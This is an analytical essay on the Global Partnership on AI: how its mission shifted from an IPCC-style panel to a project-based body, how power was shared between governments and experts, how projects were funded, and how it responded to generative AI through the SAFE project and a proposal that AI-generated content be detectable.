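# The Global Partnership on AI: its mission, its theory of change and its multistakeholder model

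## Where the mission came from, 2018 to 2020

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an international body in which governments and outside experts work on the responsible use of AI. Fourteen countries and the European Union founded it on 15 June 2020. Its secretariat is based at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation in Paris. Since July 2024, GPAI and the OECD's own AI work have formed one partnership under the GPAI name. European Union law uses the same initials for the unrelated term "general-purpose AI".

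The founders described GPAI as multistakeholder, meaning that people from science, industry and civil society take part alongside officials. The term does not specify how much those people decide. Supporters argued that such a body would help governments keep up with the technology. For that to work, the experts' output had to reach ministers and affect what they did. Between 2018 and 2020, the plan changed from a panel that would assess the science of AI to a partnership that would run projects.

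### A panel on the climate model

Canada and France put forward the idea on 7 June 2018, just before that year's G7 summit. Their *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) called for an "international study group" of government experts and specialists from science, industry and civil society. The two governments wrote that the group "must be able to work independently" as it analysed scientific, technical and socioeconomic information about AI and the consequences of its use. A task force would work out the group's scope and governance by the end of the year.

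By December 2018 the study group had become the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The name resembled that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. Simonite (2020) reported in *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* that the founders took the IPCC as their model. IPCC authors review published studies and report what is known and how firmly, but the IPCC does no research of its own.

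Under the mandate that the Prime Minister of Canada published that month, the AI panel, like the IPCC, would mainly produce "reports and assessments, at the request of its members". The principles governing the IPCC's work require its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy" (IPCC, 1998), whereas the AI panel was to analyse "in order to guide AI policy development" and the responsible adoption of AI. Promoting responsible adoption was therefore part of the mission well before the founders' published plans turned to projects.

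Navdeep Bains, Canada's innovation minister, and Cédric O, France's digital minister, made the design public in Paris on 16 May 2019. The Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), still a draft, listed ten shared values, including human rights, transparency, accountability, the protection of democratic institutions and the closing of digital divides. It acknowledged that some of these might conflict and left participants to set priorities.

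A companion fact sheet, the Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), described how the panel would work. It would have an annual high-level meeting, a steering committee with representatives of states, industry, science and civil society, an independent secretariat, and a yearly plenary of experts that would produce a report. Possible subjects included privacy, trust, the future of work, law and justice, and human rights. Participating countries would "commit to consider and advance the observations and conclusions" of the panel. The fact sheet did not mention datasets, tools or pilot schemes.

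Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest by then, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2019). With the two sponsors, Canada and France, that included every G7 country except the United States.

### The American objections and the turn to projects

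Lynne Parker, then US deputy chief technology officer, told Simonite she worried that the group "could be too heavy-handed" and would hold AI back until nobody wanted to use it. She also expected it to duplicate the OECD's work. The first worry looks overdone because, as Simonite pointed out, the group's advice would not bind governments and it would have no means of regulating companies.

The complaint about duplication was better founded. The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, the same month as the draft declaration, and more than 40 countries, including the United States, supported them by the time GPAI launched. The G20, a wider group of large economies, endorsed principles based on them in June 2019 (OECD, 2020). The OECD also had a network of AI experts advising its members. It was not obvious what another list of values and another panel of experts would add.

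France and Canada moved the plan towards the OECD. They formally proposed it at the Biarritz G7 summit in August 2019, where leaders also welcomed the OECD's willingness to support their work on AI. By early September the panel had become the Global Partnership. That month the Canadian and Quebec governments announced a centre of expertise in Montreal, with up to C$10 million of federal money over five years and C$5 million from Quebec. Part of the centre's job was to study how to strengthen Canada's capacity to commercialise and adopt AI, according to Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada's *Le gouvernement du Canada et le gouvernement du Québec annoncent la création* (2019). In October President Emmanuel Macron announced a sister centre in Paris and a secretariat at the OECD, according to the launch release in the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the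 Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*.

The OECD link answered Parker's charge of duplication. ETCentric's *U.S. Joins Global Partnership on AI to Check China's Power* supports this reading, relaying a Bloomberg report that the American delay came partly from concern about a conflict with the OECD's framework. The turn to projects is harder to trace, and neither Simonite's article nor the founding statement attributes it to Washington. Projects may well have made the plan easier for the Americans to accept, since experts who build a dataset or try out a tool are not writing restrictions, but this is an inference from how the outcome fits the American objection.

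Apart from the US position, there was another reason to favour projects. *The real AI challenge* (Hudson and Wallace, 2019) reported that more than 90 public and private groups had published guidelines on AI ethics by the autumn of 2019, with no consensus on what governments should do about them. Anna Jobin, a researcher at ETH Zurich who had analysed the guidelines, told Hudson and Wallace that general principles were not enough: "we need to work on implementation." On this view, a body devoted to assessing and restating existing work would have come late. The US position also favoured projects, and the published record does not show which reason mattered more.

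The United States joined at a video meeting of G7 science ministers on 28 May 2020. The redesign may have removed an obstacle, but Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, publicly justified joining as a response to China. He told the Associated Press, in *US Joins International AI Panel*, that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology" in ways that threaten civil liberties.

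The redesign also altered the promise of independence, replacing the independent secretariat described in the 2019 fact sheet with one housed in an intergovernmental organisation. *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019), an August editorial in *Nature*, had called for the planned group to have support and protection from undue influence. How much the change of secretariat mattered would depend on who chose and paid for the experts' work.

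### The launch in June 2020

The founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. In GPAI's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they pledged to guide the responsible development and use of AI, using research and applied activities to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI". They set up four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, and asked the experts to look first at how AI could help with Covid-19.

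The list leans more towards industry than the subjects proposed a year earlier. It has a heading for commercialisation but no longer has separate ones for law, justice and human rights. This was a change of emphasis, since the founders still tied the whole initiative to human rights and a group on responsible AI could take up any of the older subjects.

The organisation had four main parts, which GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) lays out:

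- The Council brought together ministers or deputy ministers from every member and took the final decisions.
- The experts, between 100 and 150 of them, served as individuals and carried out the projects in the working groups.
- The two centres of expertise, CEIMIA in Montreal and the research institute Inria in Paris, supported the experts.
- The secretariat at the OECD supported the Council and a Steering Committee on which governments and experts both had seats.

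### The mission in its different wordings

The line about theory and practice became GPAI's standard description of itself. It appears under "Our mission" on GPAI's website, and the Tokyo centre that joined the original two still uses it in NICT's *What is GPAI?*. But it is not in GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), the governing document that the Council approved in Tokyo in November 2022. The mission statement in that document is worded differently and comes from an older source.

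| Text | What the body was to guide | How |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate, December 2018 (Prime Minister of Canada) | "responsible adoption of AI" | Reports and assessments |
| Draft declaration, May 2019 (Government of Canada) | "responsible development, use and adoption" | Sharing research results and best practices |
| Joint statement, June 2020 (GPAI) | "responsible development and use" | Research and applied activities |
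| Terms of Reference, November 2022 (GPAI) | "responsible adoption of AI" | Applied projects, with assessment alongside |

The 2022 Terms are evidently based on the 2018 mandate. Both state the mission as to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI", followed by a nearly identical list of values, to which the Terms add gender equality and environmental and societal benefit. The mandate's next sentence says the panel was to facilitate "international collaboration". The Terms change this to "international project-oriented collaboration", and that focus on projects is most of what distinguishes the partnership from the panel.

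Paragraph 5 of the Terms also keeps the IPCC model. The IPCC's principles require it to assess scientific, technical and socio-economic information "on a comprehensive, objective, open and transparent basis" to understand climate risk, its likely impacts and "options for adaptation and mitigation". In the Terms, GPAI assesses the same three kinds of information, on the same basis, to understand the impacts of AI and "options for adaptation and mitigation". In climate policy, mitigation means cutting emissions, and adaptation means adjusting to the warming that still comes. The two words have no such settled meaning when applied to the "potential challenges" of AI, which suggests that the drafters copied the sentence with little change. The same sentence had already appeared in the 2021 FAQ, a few lines below the slogan about theory and practice.

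GPAI kept the stated aim of assessing the science but did not adopt the procedure that gives IPCC assessments their standing. Experts and governments both review IPCC documents, and a working group's conclusions become official IPCC views only once governments have accepted them in plenary. Under GPAI's Terms, the Council "welcomes and discusses" the experts' annual report, and each publication carries a disclaimer identifying whose views it contains. Any member of the United Nations can participate in the IPCC, whereas a country that wants to join GPAI must endorse the OECD's principles and win the approval of existing members. A GPAI assessment could therefore inform its members, but it could not represent a worldwide consensus of governments.

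### Theory, practice and the limits of the remit

In the slogan, "theory" mainly meant principles that already existed. Paragraph 7 of the Terms directs GPAI to the application of AI and the implementation of the OECD AI Principles, which an annex reproduces word for word. GPAI's *General Introduction* (2020), a presentation from the launch year, explains the slogan as "Project-oriented". The OECD's more recent *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* words the slogan more plainly as "bridge the gap between principles and implementation".

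The OECD AI Principles come in two sets of five. One set concerns how people and organisations should build and run AI systems:

- benefits for people and the planet, widely shared
- respect for human rights, fairness and democratic values
- transparency, so that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and can understand its results
- safety and security throughout a system's life
- accountability of those who build and run the systems

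The other set is for governments, which should invest in research, support the data and infrastructure that AI needs, adopt policies that allow testing, prepare workers for change, and cooperate internationally.

The principles are general by design. Under the transparency principle, for instance, a person harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge the outcome on the basis of "plain and easy-to-understand information". The principle does not specify what a bank must tell an applicant whose loan its software has refused, or how to check that the explanation is true. Governments should also consider "data trusts", arrangements for sharing data safely and fairly, but the text contains no instructions for setting one up. Putting the principles into practice meant working out these details. The Terms allow projects to build datasets and tools, to gather and assess existing research and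 good practices, and to identify areas for future work.

Under the same paragraph 7, GPAI concentrates on application "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", and it does not work on national defence. This excludes military uses of AI, where agreement between states might matter most. Both limits make the remit narrower than some of GPAI's sponsors had wanted. In the autumn of 2019 Macron had hoped for "a consensus on key issues, such as facial recognition", as Hudson and Wallace quoted him, and O had told Simonite that countries wishing to avoid a Chinese model of surveillance would have to "set up some rules that must be common". The 2022 Terms leave the setting of such rules to other bodies.

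The 2019 fact sheet included an undertaking that countries would consider and advance the panel's conclusions, but the Terms do not. Membership creates no legally binding obligations. The projects are to follow members' priorities and "help inform their policy-making".

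## How expert projects were meant to become policy, 2020 to 2022

GPAI's founders expected its link with the OECD to strengthen "the evidence base for policy", in the words of the launch statement. A theory of change sets out the steps from an organisation's activities to the result it wants. GPAI's 2022 Terms of Reference assign tasks to each body but do not connect them in a sequence. The sequence below is a reconstruction from those tasks, and the assumptions behind its steps are inferences.

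### From a theme to a government decision

Each cycle began when the experts, who together formed the Multistakeholder Expert Group (MEG), proposed themes for the following year. The government next in line to chair the Council then drafted its own list, drawing on the experts' proposals and consulting the current and outgoing chairs. The Executive Council, where officials from all members met three times a year, finalized the text, and the Ministerial Council approved it at its annual meeting. This process assumed that ministers could tell a year ahead which questions they would want answered.

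The four working groups then proposed projects. The Steering Committee assembled the proposals into an annual work plan, and it could change a proposal after consulting the group that proposed it. The Executive Council approved the plan. Projects for 2022 had to meet criteria that included being "impactful and practical" and responding to the Council's priorities, according to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*.

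The design rested on the assumptions that volunteers could turn a broad theme into something a ministry could use, and that a government which approved a project wanted the result. The second was weak because the Executive Council approved projects through the work plan as a whole, so a government could support the plan without intending to use anything in it.

At least three experts led each project, and all of them had to approve the output, which might be a report, a tool or a dataset. Governments had no vote on the content, but they saw work in progress. The working groups sent drafts or progress reports to the Steering Committee and the Executive Council for comment, and ran workshops for interested members.

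For the comments to matter, the drafts had to reach officials who handled the subject, and that did not happen automatically. One project published recommendations in 2021 on using AI to discover drugs, but a year later its leads still listed contact with members' public health representatives as a next step.

The MEG reviewed the finished outputs and summarised them in an annual report, which could include practical recommendations. Ministers welcomed and discussed the results, and the Terms allowed them to issue public statements or recommendations of their own "when appropriate". A ministerial recommendation would have given the experts' advice governments' public backing. This step relied on interest at a yearly meeting reaching the departments that write rules and spend money.

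The Terms set out how a project reached the ministers' meeting, but they contain no procedure for the last step, in which a member changes a policy because of the project. That step depended on each government's interest. GPAI expected members to uphold the shared principles and pay a share of the secretariat's costs, but it did not require them to answer a recommendation, explain why they had ignored one or report what they had used. The Ministerial Council could expel a member by a two-thirds vote for failing to uphold the shared principles, but the Terms set no penalty for neglecting the experts' work.

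### How experts and governments shared power

Experts came closest to equality with governments on the Steering Committee. Under the 2022 Terms, governments held six of its twelve seats, the MEG's chair held one, and science, industry, civil society, trade unions and international organisations had one each. The chairs of the Council and the MEG led the committee jointly.

If anyone objected to a proposal, the committee could pass it only with a two-thirds majority, or eight votes when all twelve members voted. Neither side could reach eight without at least two votes from the other, so the experts had a real say over the work plan and over which experts joined which working group. On most other matters the committee could only advise or propose, and the Council, where experts had no vote, decided. The committee's parity ended in 2024, when a concept note from GPAI (2024) made the non-government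 groups observers in the new main working body.

The 2022 Terms replaced rules dating from GPAI's first year. GPAI's FAQ of November 2021 summarises how the older arrangement worked.

| Subject | Older rules, as summarised in November 2021 | Terms of November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering Committee | Five government and six non-government seats | Six government and six expert seats |
| Countries applying to join | Steering Committee assessed them and made a recommendation | Executive Council assessed them; Steering Committee could offer views |
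| Creating working groups | Steering Committee | Executive Council, on the committee's proposal |
| Secretariat's budget | Mainly voluntary contributions | Voluntary contributions in equal shares |

Ministers welcomed the revision as a way to strengthen dialogue between members and experts, according to the translated declaration that the French news site ActuIA published. Yet the first three changes in the table favoured governments. The experts lost their one-seat majority on the committee, and the committee lost its leading role in vetting new members and setting up groups. The FAQ is a short summary, so the older rules may have had qualifications that would narrow the difference.

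Governments also controlled who became an expert. The Executive Council appointed every expert for a renewable three-year term, on the Steering Committee's recommendation. People could nominate themselves, but GPAI did not admit any self-nominated experts until 2021, when it admitted 15.

The 2022 Terms capped the group at six experts per member and let each member nominate up to three. GPAI had 29 members in March 2024, according to CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025). At that size, the group could have up to 174 experts, and members could nominate up to 87 of them. This left at least half the places open to people who nominated themselves. The Executive Council had to approve both kinds of nominee.

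Once appointed, the experts had a good deal of freedom. They did not represent an employer or a country, and they elected the MEG's chair and the heads of the working groups. The Executive Council could exclude an expert for a conflict of interest or for acting against the shared values, but the Terms gave it no power to rewrite a report.

GPAI's outputs carried disclaimers separating the experts' views from those of governments. The 2022 annual report opens with a notice that it reflects the experts' personal opinions and not necessarily the views of GPAI or its members. This allowed experts to publish without getting 25 governments to agree to every sentence, and allowed governments to welcome a report without accepting anything in it.

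GPAI did not pay its experts. According to its 2021 FAQ, it asked them for about six to eight hours a month and left them to cover their own travel or find a sponsor. If 150 experts each gave that much time, they would contribute 900 to 1,200 hours a month, roughly the work of six or seven full-time staff. In 2023 the MEG had 18 projects to deliver. Unpaid service favours people whose employers will count it as part of the job, as universities often do.

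The make-up of the group fits that explanation, though it does not prove it. In November 2023 there were 150 experts, with these shares by sector in GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report 2023* (2023):

- science, 56%
- industry, 21%
- civil society, 8%
- international organisations, 7%
- government, 6%
- trade unions, 2%

That is about 84 scientists and three trade unionists. The Terms had asked the Executive Council and the Steering Committee to work towards a balance between stakeholder groups, and on this evidence they had not achieved one. Trade unions had one seat on the Steering Committee, the same as science, which partly made up for the imbalance. But the working groups chose the project proposals, by a two-thirds majority of their members. A body that builds tools and datasets needs many researchers, but it is hard to see how three people could speak for workers across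 a programme that included an entire working group on the future of work.

### Paying for the projects

GPAI had no single budget. Members shared the cost of the secretariat, while the centres in Montreal and Paris depended on separate national funding. Canada had already committed its money at the launch, but Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* noted that the other members had not yet revealed their contributions.

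Funding for individual projects was separate. A government or an outside organisation could contribute through one of the centres, which had to notify the Executive Council and the Steering Committee in advance of any significant support. A single member could stop the collaboration by objecting. More than two years after the launch, the 2022 Terms still provided no working central fund for projects. They allowed for a common pool of seed money under the secretariat, but the Executive Council first had to write rules for it.

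The Brookings commentary *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) traces much of GPAI's trouble to this structure. It describes paying into another country's national centre as "nearly impossible" for a government. Canada and France had also attracted members with the expectation that contributions would be small, in kind or voluntary. The resulting uncertainty led to frequent staff turnover and slowed the early work. The commentary estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

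Brookings also argues that the two centres oversaw all the substantive work, so that other members felt the founders were in control. The Terms instead describe the centres as providing "operational and administrative assistance" under the Executive Council's direction. Both accounts can be right, because staff who organise meetings, hire specialists and administer money can shape a project without formal power over it. But the commentary cites no case in which a centre overrode the other members, so its claim is best read as an informed account of how those members felt about the arrangement.

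### How far the data trusts project got

In a data trust, trustees manage data on behalf of the people it concerns. The OECD AI Principles mention data trusts but give no instructions for them, so data trusts were a fair test of GPAI's promise to put principles into practice.

The data governance working group published a review of existing designs and of the laws that would support them. It then explored three climate-related uses: cycling in London, small farms in India and climate migration in Peru. Its collaborators included the UK government's Office for AI and the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit. The experts concluded that communities could share data in this way only with sustainable finance and suitable laws.

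By late 2022 they had widened the subject to "data institutions", a term that also covers cooperatives and other bodies that look after data for others. They were consulting refugee organisations and communities around Lake Chad about what such an institution would have to offer before people would trust it with their information.

The project completed most of the steps meant to turn expert work into policy. It matched the Council's priority on climate change, secured approval, produced its outputs and led to a recommendation in the annual report that members consider investing in institutions that hold and share data. In their November 2022 declaration, ministers named data trusts among the year's accomplishments. But the project's achievements listed in the experts' 2022 report do not include the last step, a government founding a data trust or changing a law. British participation shows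 that one government was close to the work, but not that the work changed that government's policy.

Other projects had more tangible government support. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority joined a project on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let analysts use data without exposing private details. France, Germany, Poland and Singapore tested an online portal to help small businesses find AI products. The United Kingdom provided significant funding for a catalogue of data useful for cutting carbon emissions. These documented links between experts and governments are worth more than a statement in a declaration, but the report does not describe any policy change that resulted from them.

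The report made that gap easy to miss because it defined a project's impact as what the project had delivered and how it contributed to GPAI's priorities and the UN Sustainable Development Goals. By that definition, a project could have an impact before any government had used it. The entry for the privacy project even records the partnership with Singapore as "government adoption", although the demonstrations that the partnership was meant to support had not yet happened.

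### The experts' complaint and their remedy

The experts knew that the MEG's connection to member governments was weak. In the 2022 report, they made reviewing and strengthening it their "overarching priority" for 2023, ahead of every technical subject. They wrote that GPAI could fulfil its mission only if the two sides worked together "from conception through to implementation". In her foreword, Joanna Shields, the outgoing MEG chair, called for governments to trust the experts and listen to them.

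The report's first recommendation was that each member consider adopting particular projects from the 2023 work plan. Adopting a project meant joining its steering group, or helping to expand it and use its results. The report offered four existing collaborations as models, including the work on data trusts and the partnership with Singapore.

Involving governments from the start was a sensible revision to the theory of change. A government that joins a project at the start can ask for something it needs, and at least one of its officials will understand the result. Previously, governments had to find a use for finished work. But adoption remained voluntary, and the new approach suited governments with staff and money to spare. A project shaped around one ministry's needs might also be less useful to the other members.

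The experts' wording also made their recommendations harder to act on. Ten of the twelve asked members to "consider" something. One asked them to consider the merits of "either a formal AI regulation framework or industry guidelines", which gave ministers little guidance because these are opposite answers to one of the main questions in AI policy.

According to Brookings, the experts joined believing they would make policy recommendations and take part in international policymaking. Governments, including the United States and some large European countries, had insisted from the start that officials with formal mandates would make policy and that GPAI would supply practical tools. This mismatch, it says, frustrated the experts and led to "a dearth of useful outputs".

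If that is right, closer contact could not have solved the problem, because governments had never wanted the kind of advice the experts hoped to give. The Terms partly support this reading, since they keep GPAI away from high-level norms and policy. But they also provide for practical recommendations from the working groups, so the experts had some reason to expect governments to listen. The 2022 revision did not resolve this ambiguity.

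The annual timetable added a difficulty that neither diagnosis covers. The experts began collecting ideas for the 2023 projects in January 2022, the Council was to approve the projects in November, and the work would run through the following year. Nearly two years could therefore pass between the proposal of an idea and the delivery of results to ministers. The 2022 report identified foundation models, large AI systems that developers can adapt to many tasks, as an area GPAI needed to explore, and it warned of misinformation and fraud. None of the 18 projects listed for 2023 was mainly about foundation models. The closest response was a project on regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings for trying out new technology, which the experts presented as a first step towards more agile governance.

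## Generative AI changes the agenda, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the same month GPAI's ministers met in Tokyo and the Council was due to approve the projects for 2023. On the usual timetable, a project responding to ChatGPT would have started in 2024 and delivered its results at the end of that year, but some governments wanted help much sooner.

### An American request and a Japanese summit

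The United States was the first to ask about generative AI. Inma Martinez, the technology adviser who had taken over as chair of the MEG, wrote in GPAI's annual report for 2023 that the American members wanted "a quick analysis" of how it would add to the existing problems. In January 2023 she called together the working groups' co-chairs and the expert support centres and proposed a Town Hall where officials and experts could question one another freely.

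The Town Hall took place on 15 May 2023. Officials asked which risks existing rules did not cover, whether large language models needed their own requirements, and how people could tell machine-made content from human work. They also raised copyright, personal data and the liability of AI providers. The experts recommended giving scientists and developers outside the big companies the resources to build AI themselves.

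The meeting took place four months after the January planning session, too late to count as a quick analysis, and the annual report does not mention a written analysis. Martinez credited her direct relationship with one member government for the experts' ability to respond at all. She asked for a protocol that would let experts alert governments to new developments, which suggests that GPAI had no reliable procedure for urgent work. A government without such a contact might have had to wait for the next year's themes.

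Five days after the Town Hall, the G7 leaders issued their *Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué* (2023). They told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on generative AI, in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI. The leaders encouraged the OECD to consider analysing the impact of policy developments, and GPAI "to conduct practical projects". They set no budget or deadline for the projects.

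GPAI's place in the G7 communiqué more likely came from Japan's overlapping roles than from the Town Hall, although this is an inference from who held which post. Japan chaired both the G7 and GPAI's Council that year, and Yoichi Iida, a Japanese official, told a session of the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in Kyoto that his job covered both bodies. The experts' annual report presents the G7's decision as a sequel to the Town Hall, but the five days between them left very little time for one to cause the other.

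The OECD acted on its part of the mandate within days, holding an online expert meeting on 31 May, according to its *Expert Roundtable on Generative AI* (2023), though a roundtable is easier to arrange than a project. The co-chairs of the OECD group behind the meeting included Francesca Rossi of IBM and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who were also GPAI experts, so the two bodies were already drawing on some of the same people to answer the same request.

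GPAI gave its own response at the Kyoto session in October, recorded in the IGF's *Open Forum #111 GPAI* (2023). Martinez matched the experts' projects to the G7's list of concerns. The annual report gives the total as 18 "solutions" to ten areas of concern, and the MEG also had 18 projects that year. Her examples included an online portal for small businesses, a study of intellectual property and a project on farming, all started before ChatGPT appeared. The total was therefore high in large part because the G7's list was broad.

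Alan Paic, the head of GPAI's secretariat, told the session about two recent reports, one on generative AI and jobs and one on detecting AI-generated content. The detection report came from the Social Media Governance project, which had been running since 2020. Its team published the report only two months after the Town Hall, while the experts' new project on generative AI was still a proposal.

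### The Innovation Workshop in Montreal

The experts tried to strengthen their weak connection to governments by involving officials before a project took shape. They took this approach at GPAI's first Innovation Workshop, held in Montreal on 25 and 26 September 2023.

The organisers used a design method called the Double Diamond, in which participants explore a problem broadly and narrow it to the part that matters most, then do the same with possible solutions. Members had already answered a survey about their challenges and priorities. On the first day, mixed teams of officials and experts compared problems, proposed solutions and chose among them. On the second day, they wrote roadmaps and presented them to the other teams.

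GPAI counted 80 participants from 18 countries at the workshop. CEIMIA, the Montreal centre that helped organise it, reported nearly 110 people, including 19 GPAI experts and 59 government representatives from 18 countries, a ratio of about three officials to each expert. These two groups add up to 78, so GPAI's count may leave out staff and guests.

Two of the three planned tracks dealt with generative AI, one with governing it and the other with limiting its harmful effects. The organisers cancelled the third, on climate change, because too few people were interested. Climate change was one of the four priorities members had set for the experts, so the cancellation suggests how far generative AI had displaced the older agenda.

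The teams proposed 44 initiatives, mostly on education, safety, public awareness, standards and the assessment of AI systems. Participants gave the workshop an average of 9 out of 10. These figures show that people came and liked it, but a better test of the repaired link would be whether governments took up the results. Five of the workshop's ideas went into the 2024 work plan:

- coordinating access to computing power
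- a GPAI Academy, which would start with five-minute educational videos
- audits of how AI developers comply with safety codes of conduct
- an online space for collaboration within GPAI
- a project on using AI against climate change, despite the cancelled track

The new projects needed more money than Canada and France provided in the basic annual budget, so the experts offered them to governments for "immediate adoption". Paic said in Kyoto that a seed fund would let other members contribute too. The workshop had brought governments in at the start of the process, but each project still needed a government to volunteer to pay for it.

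### The 2024 work plan and the New Delhi declaration

The plan for 2024 contained 25 projects, 12 of them new and 13 continuing from 2023. Five had generative AI or generative models in their titles. Four of these were new: the Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE) project and three studies of work, which covered the labour market in South America, the professions (starting with medicine), and people's expectations of generative AI in their jobs. The fifth, on rights over data that many people create together, continued from 2023.

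Five is a minimum, because a project's title may not show everything it covers. The Social Media Governance project worked on AI-generated content, and the proposed audits of safety codes would have concerned the developers of advanced models. Even so, most of the plan continued earlier work, such as helping small firms adopt AI and promoting fair working conditions where employers use it.

Ministers met in New Delhi in December 2023 and adopted a declaration, which the OECD lists in *GPAI Declarations*. According to *GPAI member nations unanimously adopt New Delhi declaration*, all 29 members supported it and committed to work together on beneficial uses of AI and on a global framework for safe and trusted AI. This commitment went beyond GPAI's Terms of Reference, which kept the partnership away from high-level norms.

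According to Insights on India's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2023), the declaration acknowledged both the economic promise and the risks of advanced AI, and called for fair access to the resources needed to build it. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the Indian minister who presented the declaration, stressed that AI's benefits should reach developing countries. IAS Exam Portal's *The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contrasts this balance with the declaration from the Bletchley Park summit in Britain a month earlier, where governments had concentrated on risk.

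India also added two themes to GPAI's agenda, sustainable agriculture and collaborative AI, as the OECD's *Report on GPAI Sustainable Agriculture Convening* (2025) records. For generative AI, the summit's most practical decisions were to launch SAFE and appoint a third expert support centre, in Tokyo, to help with that work.

### What became of SAFE

After the Town Hall, the experts had proposed SAFE as GPAI's first project to span all four working groups. They wanted a dedicated team to cover whatever the groups missed and answer members' questions about generative AI as they arose. Such a team could have handled urgent requests like the one from the United States.

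The GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *SAFE Project* describes the version of the project in the 2024 work plan. The team would map the organisations and companies working on AI safety, assess how effective and feasible their solutions were, and present the solutions to GPAI's members and partners. This plan was closer to a research programme than to an advice service.

GPAI did not officially announce the Tokyo centre until a meeting in July 2024. At that meeting, members also agreed to combine GPAI with the OECD's AI work, and SAFE became an OECD project. Its co-leads, Martinez and Cyrus Hodes, set up three tracks: the technical safety of large language models, the governance of their data, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The centre invited about 400 GPAI and OECD experts to take part and selected 18.

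The SAFE project's participants first met as a full group on 10 October 2024, almost 17 months after the Town Hall. According to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Report on the SAFE Project Plenary Meeting* (2024), they worried that policymakers' knowledge was falling behind and wanted contact with the AI safety institutes that several governments had set up, which gave those governments their own specialists to consult. Yuko Harayama, who headed the centre, replied that collaboration had begun, but that the institutes would coordinate among themselves before forming partnerships with outside bodies such as GPAI.

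By the end of 2024, SAFE's working groups had met seven times and its leaders had given progress reports in November and December. SAFE had not published a report or a database, although the Tokyo centre says the project's work ended at the end of the year. The merger cannot fully explain the delay. The OECD's *Responsible AI Working Group* lists a series of reports from other GPAI projects dated 3 December 2024. Those teams had gone through the same reorganisation, though they had started the year with experts and centres in place.

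SAFE's leaders presented their results in Paris in February 2025, and the OECD published the two reports that September. *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how safety institutes, researchers and companies test language models, including by examining a model's internal workings, auditing its training data and attacking it to expose weaknesses. The review found that engineers, regulators and policymakers used words such as "safety" and "alignment" in different senses, which made it harder for countries to agree on policy.

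The other report, *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* (Hodes and Corruble, 2025), accompanied a searchable database and described about 80 articles that connect AI risks to ways of reducing them. An official can look up a risk, such as AI-assisted hacking, and see whether anyone has a remedy, which is a useful starting point for deciding what research to fund.

The database was incomplete when measured against the three steps. According to its summary, it catalogues organisations and researchers, but a later section lists information about them among the planned additions. Hodes and Corruble also explain that the database mainly catalogues solutions, without the comprehensive evaluation that was the purpose of the second step. The published text has a placeholder where the platform's web address should be.

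Both reports carry a notice that GPAI and OECD members did not approve them, because the experts had planned them before the merger. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, helped fund SAFE's mapping, along with the Tokyo centre and the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai. The Dubai school has since expanded the mapping into a project called GRASP, according to the OECD's *AI safety solutions mapping*. Neither report records a government using the mapping to make a decision.

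### Did the experts' work enter the law?

Martinez made a much stronger claim for the experts' work in the 2023 annual report. She wrote that some of their responses to the Hiroshima list had gone before the US Congress and the European Commission and had "been incorporated into Executive Orders and AI directives", but she did not name an order, a directive or a clause. In Kyoto a month earlier, she had mentioned Congress and the European Parliament and given the Social Media Governance project's proposal on detection as her example. That proposal is specific enough to compare with the laws that followed.

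*State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi et al., July 2023) called for a new legal duty. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would have to demonstrate a reliable way of detecting the model's output. The developer would also have to offer the public a free tool for checking whether a text or image came from the model. Teachers could use the tool on essays, and social media companies could use it against disinformation campaigns.

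The paper left the choice of method to developers. A company might hide a watermark in the output, a pattern that software can recognise, or look for statistical regularities in the text. It might also keep a log of everything the model produced and compare suspect passages with it, as a plagiarism checker does. The paper suggested that a log would hold up better when someone paraphrased the text to escape detection.

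The evidence that detection was feasible came partly from OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, an earlier language model, in 2019. Detection software was about 95% accurate on passages of around 200 words, but accuracy fell as low as 74% for versions of the model adapted to a particular subject. GPT-2 was much weaker than ChatGPT, so these results provided limited support for a rule about the newest systems.

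A year later, the team cited a newspaper report that OpenAI had an unreleased detector for ChatGPT's text that was 99.9% effective on long enough passages. Nearly 30% of surveyed users reportedly said they would use ChatGPT less if it allowed detection and a rival did not. If the report is right, companies could build good detectors but had a commercial reason to withhold them, which strengthens the case for a rule that applies to all of them.

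Martinez described the idea in Kyoto as "Not a policy, not a framework", but it had been explicitly proposed as a principle for legislation. According to the Brookings account, governments had never wanted this kind of advice from GPAI.

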